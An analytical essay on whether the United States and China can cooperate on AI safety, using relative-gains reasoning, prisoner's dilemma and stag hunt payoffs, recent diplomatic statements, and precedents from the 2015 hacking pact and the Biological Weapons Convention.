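The value of cooperation to a state can be written as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose a joint project on testing AI models is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is 1, the project is still worth 1 to the United States, so it should take part. If *k* is 2, the value falls to −1 and it should refuse, although the project would make Americans safer. The project breaks even for the United States when *k* is 1.5.

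The size of *k* depends on what a rival can do with its gains. The United States does not much mind if Canada profits more from a trade deal, because Canada will not use the money against it. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation mainly when states might turn them into military force, and both the American and Chinese governments fear this with AI.

The size of the advantage AI would give is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would let anyone dominate a rival, because the rival could steal or imitate the model or sabotage the data centre. They concede that AI that rapidly improves itself might create a much larger lead. Anyone who expects that will give *k* a high value and refuse almost any cooperation.

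Negotiators can also combine projects so that both countries gain equally. If one project were worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, and a second were worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, the two together would be worth 7 to each. Negotiators can also choose to cooperate on things that give away little, as American officials did when they described the first safety locks for nuclear weapons.

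China also has reason to be wary of cooperating. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing wonders what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts its access to computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably fear that shared limits would lock in the American lead.

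### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How closely the two sides need to check on each other depends on what each would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, whereas in a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can catch a hare alone.

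Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for both games, in which the players choose whether to race to build AI that matches the best human experts. The tables list the American payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

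| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this payoff table, the United States should hold back if China does and race if China races. The tables differ because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is more dangerous than its supporters believe, winning it brings less than they expect, and cooperation has benefits of its own.

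Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one-third. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, raised a common objection to any agreement in September 2026 when he said that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His point is nearly decisive if the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, imperfect inspections are enough if they make compliance likely enough for both sides to prefer cooperating.

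The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order. But the threshold for cooperating rises the more a government fears coming second. If holding back while the other side races scored −5 instead of 0, the United States would need to be more than 75% confident that China would also hold back. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies an even larger loss.

Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma too, if the two sides play repeatedly. Suppose both would race forever after the first betrayal. With the payoffs in the first table, a cheat gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least one-half. This fails if the winner of a single round can dominate the loser permanently, so belief in such a decisive win does more than rivalry itself to make cooperation look foolish.

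### Evidence about which game it is

American politicians of both parties talk as if the United States were in an AI race with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke privately to Biden's senior officials and concluded that the officials' top priority was keeping China from winning. Such talk can create the race it describes, because a rival who hears it has more reason to hurry.

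Evidence on whether China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. It also finds less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. But in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

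Chinese restraint may also simply reflect a shortage of chips, which would be hard to distinguish from a choice not to race. China's behaviour when it can buy chips would be a better test. Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could get under licence because China was building its own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A country racing in earnest would probably buy every chip it could, though it might not if it had better ones from smugglers or foreign data centres.

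Some of the evidence against a race is becoming outdated, such as the free movement of researchers between countries, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited in 2025. Washington has since briefly cut off foreign citizens' access to two American models, and Chinese authorities had already advised leading researchers against visiting the United States.

The two countries may also face a different game on each issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The researchers chose those labels, so they are not evidence about governments, but they are plausible because a secret stock of better drones could win a battle, while a laboratory gains little by letting its own AI agents escape.

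Neither table allows for one side being ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the cost of catastrophe is high enough, both sides pause without needing to trust each other. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt, or a lopsided one in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. American officials should worry most about the lopsided case if they slow down alone.

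### Whether the governments can deliver

A president can promise something that the rest of the government does not want. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the accident-prevention memorandum the two militaries have been negotiating since Xi's visit has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, blames similar divisions for Washington's latest chip controls. Beijing therefore has good reason both to value its relationship with Trump and to doubt promises that depend on him alone, when he has two years left in office.

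Xi faces less open opposition, but outsiders cannot easily see whether Chinese agencies have followed his orders. In both countries, companies build the most powerful models, and neither government can promise what those companies will do unless it has a law or some other means of controlling them.

The best reply is to start with promises that the officials responsible already want to keep. In November 2026 working groups from the two militaries met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The Shanghai meeting went ahead two days after the new American chip rule. China had cut off military talks over earlier disputes, so this is modest evidence that such talks can survive one, although relations between the presidents were warm at the time.

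### Cheap talk and the wish to stay ahead

Sceptics regard most Chinese statements on AI as cheap talk, meaning messages that an insincere sender would also send because they require no sacrifice. Kania makes the most detailed version of this charge, suspecting that China was using its weapons proposal as propaganda.

Robert Aumann, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, pointed out in 1990 that talking may not help much in a stag hunt, even though each side mainly needs to know what the other intends. In the second table, a government that secretly planned to race would still want its rival to hold back, because it would then score 3 instead of 1. It would therefore send the same friendly message as an honest government. American officials can thus learn little about what China will do from Xi's repeated calls for human control, however sincere he is.

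Once Xi has endorsed human control in public, Chinese negotiators will find it harder to call the subject an American trap, as officials did in 2024. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries to "create political space" for their officials, according to the Associated Press.

Chinese critics likewise charge that American offers of cooperation are meant to preserve an American lead, and they can quote Americans in support. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown that would include China and for continued limits on the chips China can buy. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

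David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown, but the ministry's reply did not go that far. It criticised confrontation and called on all parties to work together on AI. The proposal it was answering would have slowed both countries while keeping America ahead. How Beijing would respond to a slowdown on equal terms is unknown. It might refuse, since a country that is behind has the most to lose by stopping.

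Americans who defend seeking a lead argue that a country a year ahead can spend six months on safety without falling behind, while one that is level cannot. But they don't say how large the lead must be. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and found that no one had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in broad tests, yet Americans keep finding other signs that China is catching up, such as its electricity supply or its returning scientists. Qian notes, however, that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. An offer to slow down once America is far enough ahead isn't a commitment, because nobody could say when America would have to keep it.

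Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, responded to the Chinese charge on 1 December 2026, saying that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" but insisting on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Chinese officials may take that insistence as confirming their suspicions. But an offer made from mixed motives can still have value, because a government is more likely to keep a promise that also serves its own interests.

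### How much to attempt

American specialists mostly expect little cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports, but also sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, which suggests that Trump's support could fade if a Chinese model caught up.

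Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This approach has the advantage of requiring only the first of the four premises, but the two governments could talk for years without doing anything.

Chinese advocates of cooperation have more ambitious aims but are vaguer about how to achieve them. Huiyao Wang, who founded the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was a growing need for cooperation and asked how the two countries could "manage the balance". Neither statement specifies what China would give up.

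Trump is willing to hold talks but refuses to accept limits. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he fears rules would let China overtake the United States, and that he opposed global regulation at the Shenzhen summit while Xi called for coordination on safety. His position is compatible with an incident channel but not with a limit on training.

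### The hacking agreement of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. It was a commitment in the strict sense because it named an act that an investigator could detect.

Chinese hackers were stealing from American firms and China benefited, so the 2015 agreement between the two countries on commercial hacking did not begin with a shared harm. Xi agreed under pressure, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 and newspapers reported in the summer of 2015 that Washington was preparing sanctions.

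The agreement seemed to work at first, but it probably reinforced a decline in hacking from China that was already under way. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at the time, which may have disrupted their hackers.

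In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The prosecutors said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and American officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promise. China denied the accusations. If the charges are right, the military's hackers had cut back while the intelligence service kept hacking.

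The case supports the premise about checking better than the one about delivery. Private security companies detected the intrusions and could often trace them, so the United States learned that the promise was failing. But the threat of American penalties, which had produced the promise, lost much of its force once the trade war began, because China expected penalties whatever it did. An AI agreement would start from a stronger shared interest, but violations such as a secret training run could be harder to detect than a break-in on a victim's own network.

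### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From the early 1970s it built a secret weapons programme, partly disguised as civilian drug research, that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

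The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical evidence against relying on self-interest in place of inspection. The Soviet government wanted the weapons even though they endangered its own citizens, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were also cheating. If that belief drove the programme, inspections might have prevented it, as the stag hunt would predict. If Soviet officials wanted an advantage regardless, inspections would have had to be good enough to catch them.

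Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention hurt the United States less than one might expect. Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and germ weapons were cheap enough for poorer enemies to copy. American security didn't depend on Soviet compliance, so the cheating did not overturn the balance of power. The United States and China could test a promise about AI by asking whether they would still want to keep it if the other side were cheating. A ban on companies testing hacking agents on the open internet passes easily, but a promise to hold back a frontier model may not, so it would need inspectors.

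Inspections are hard to add to an existing treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the visits would expose commercial and defence secrets and still miss determined cheats.
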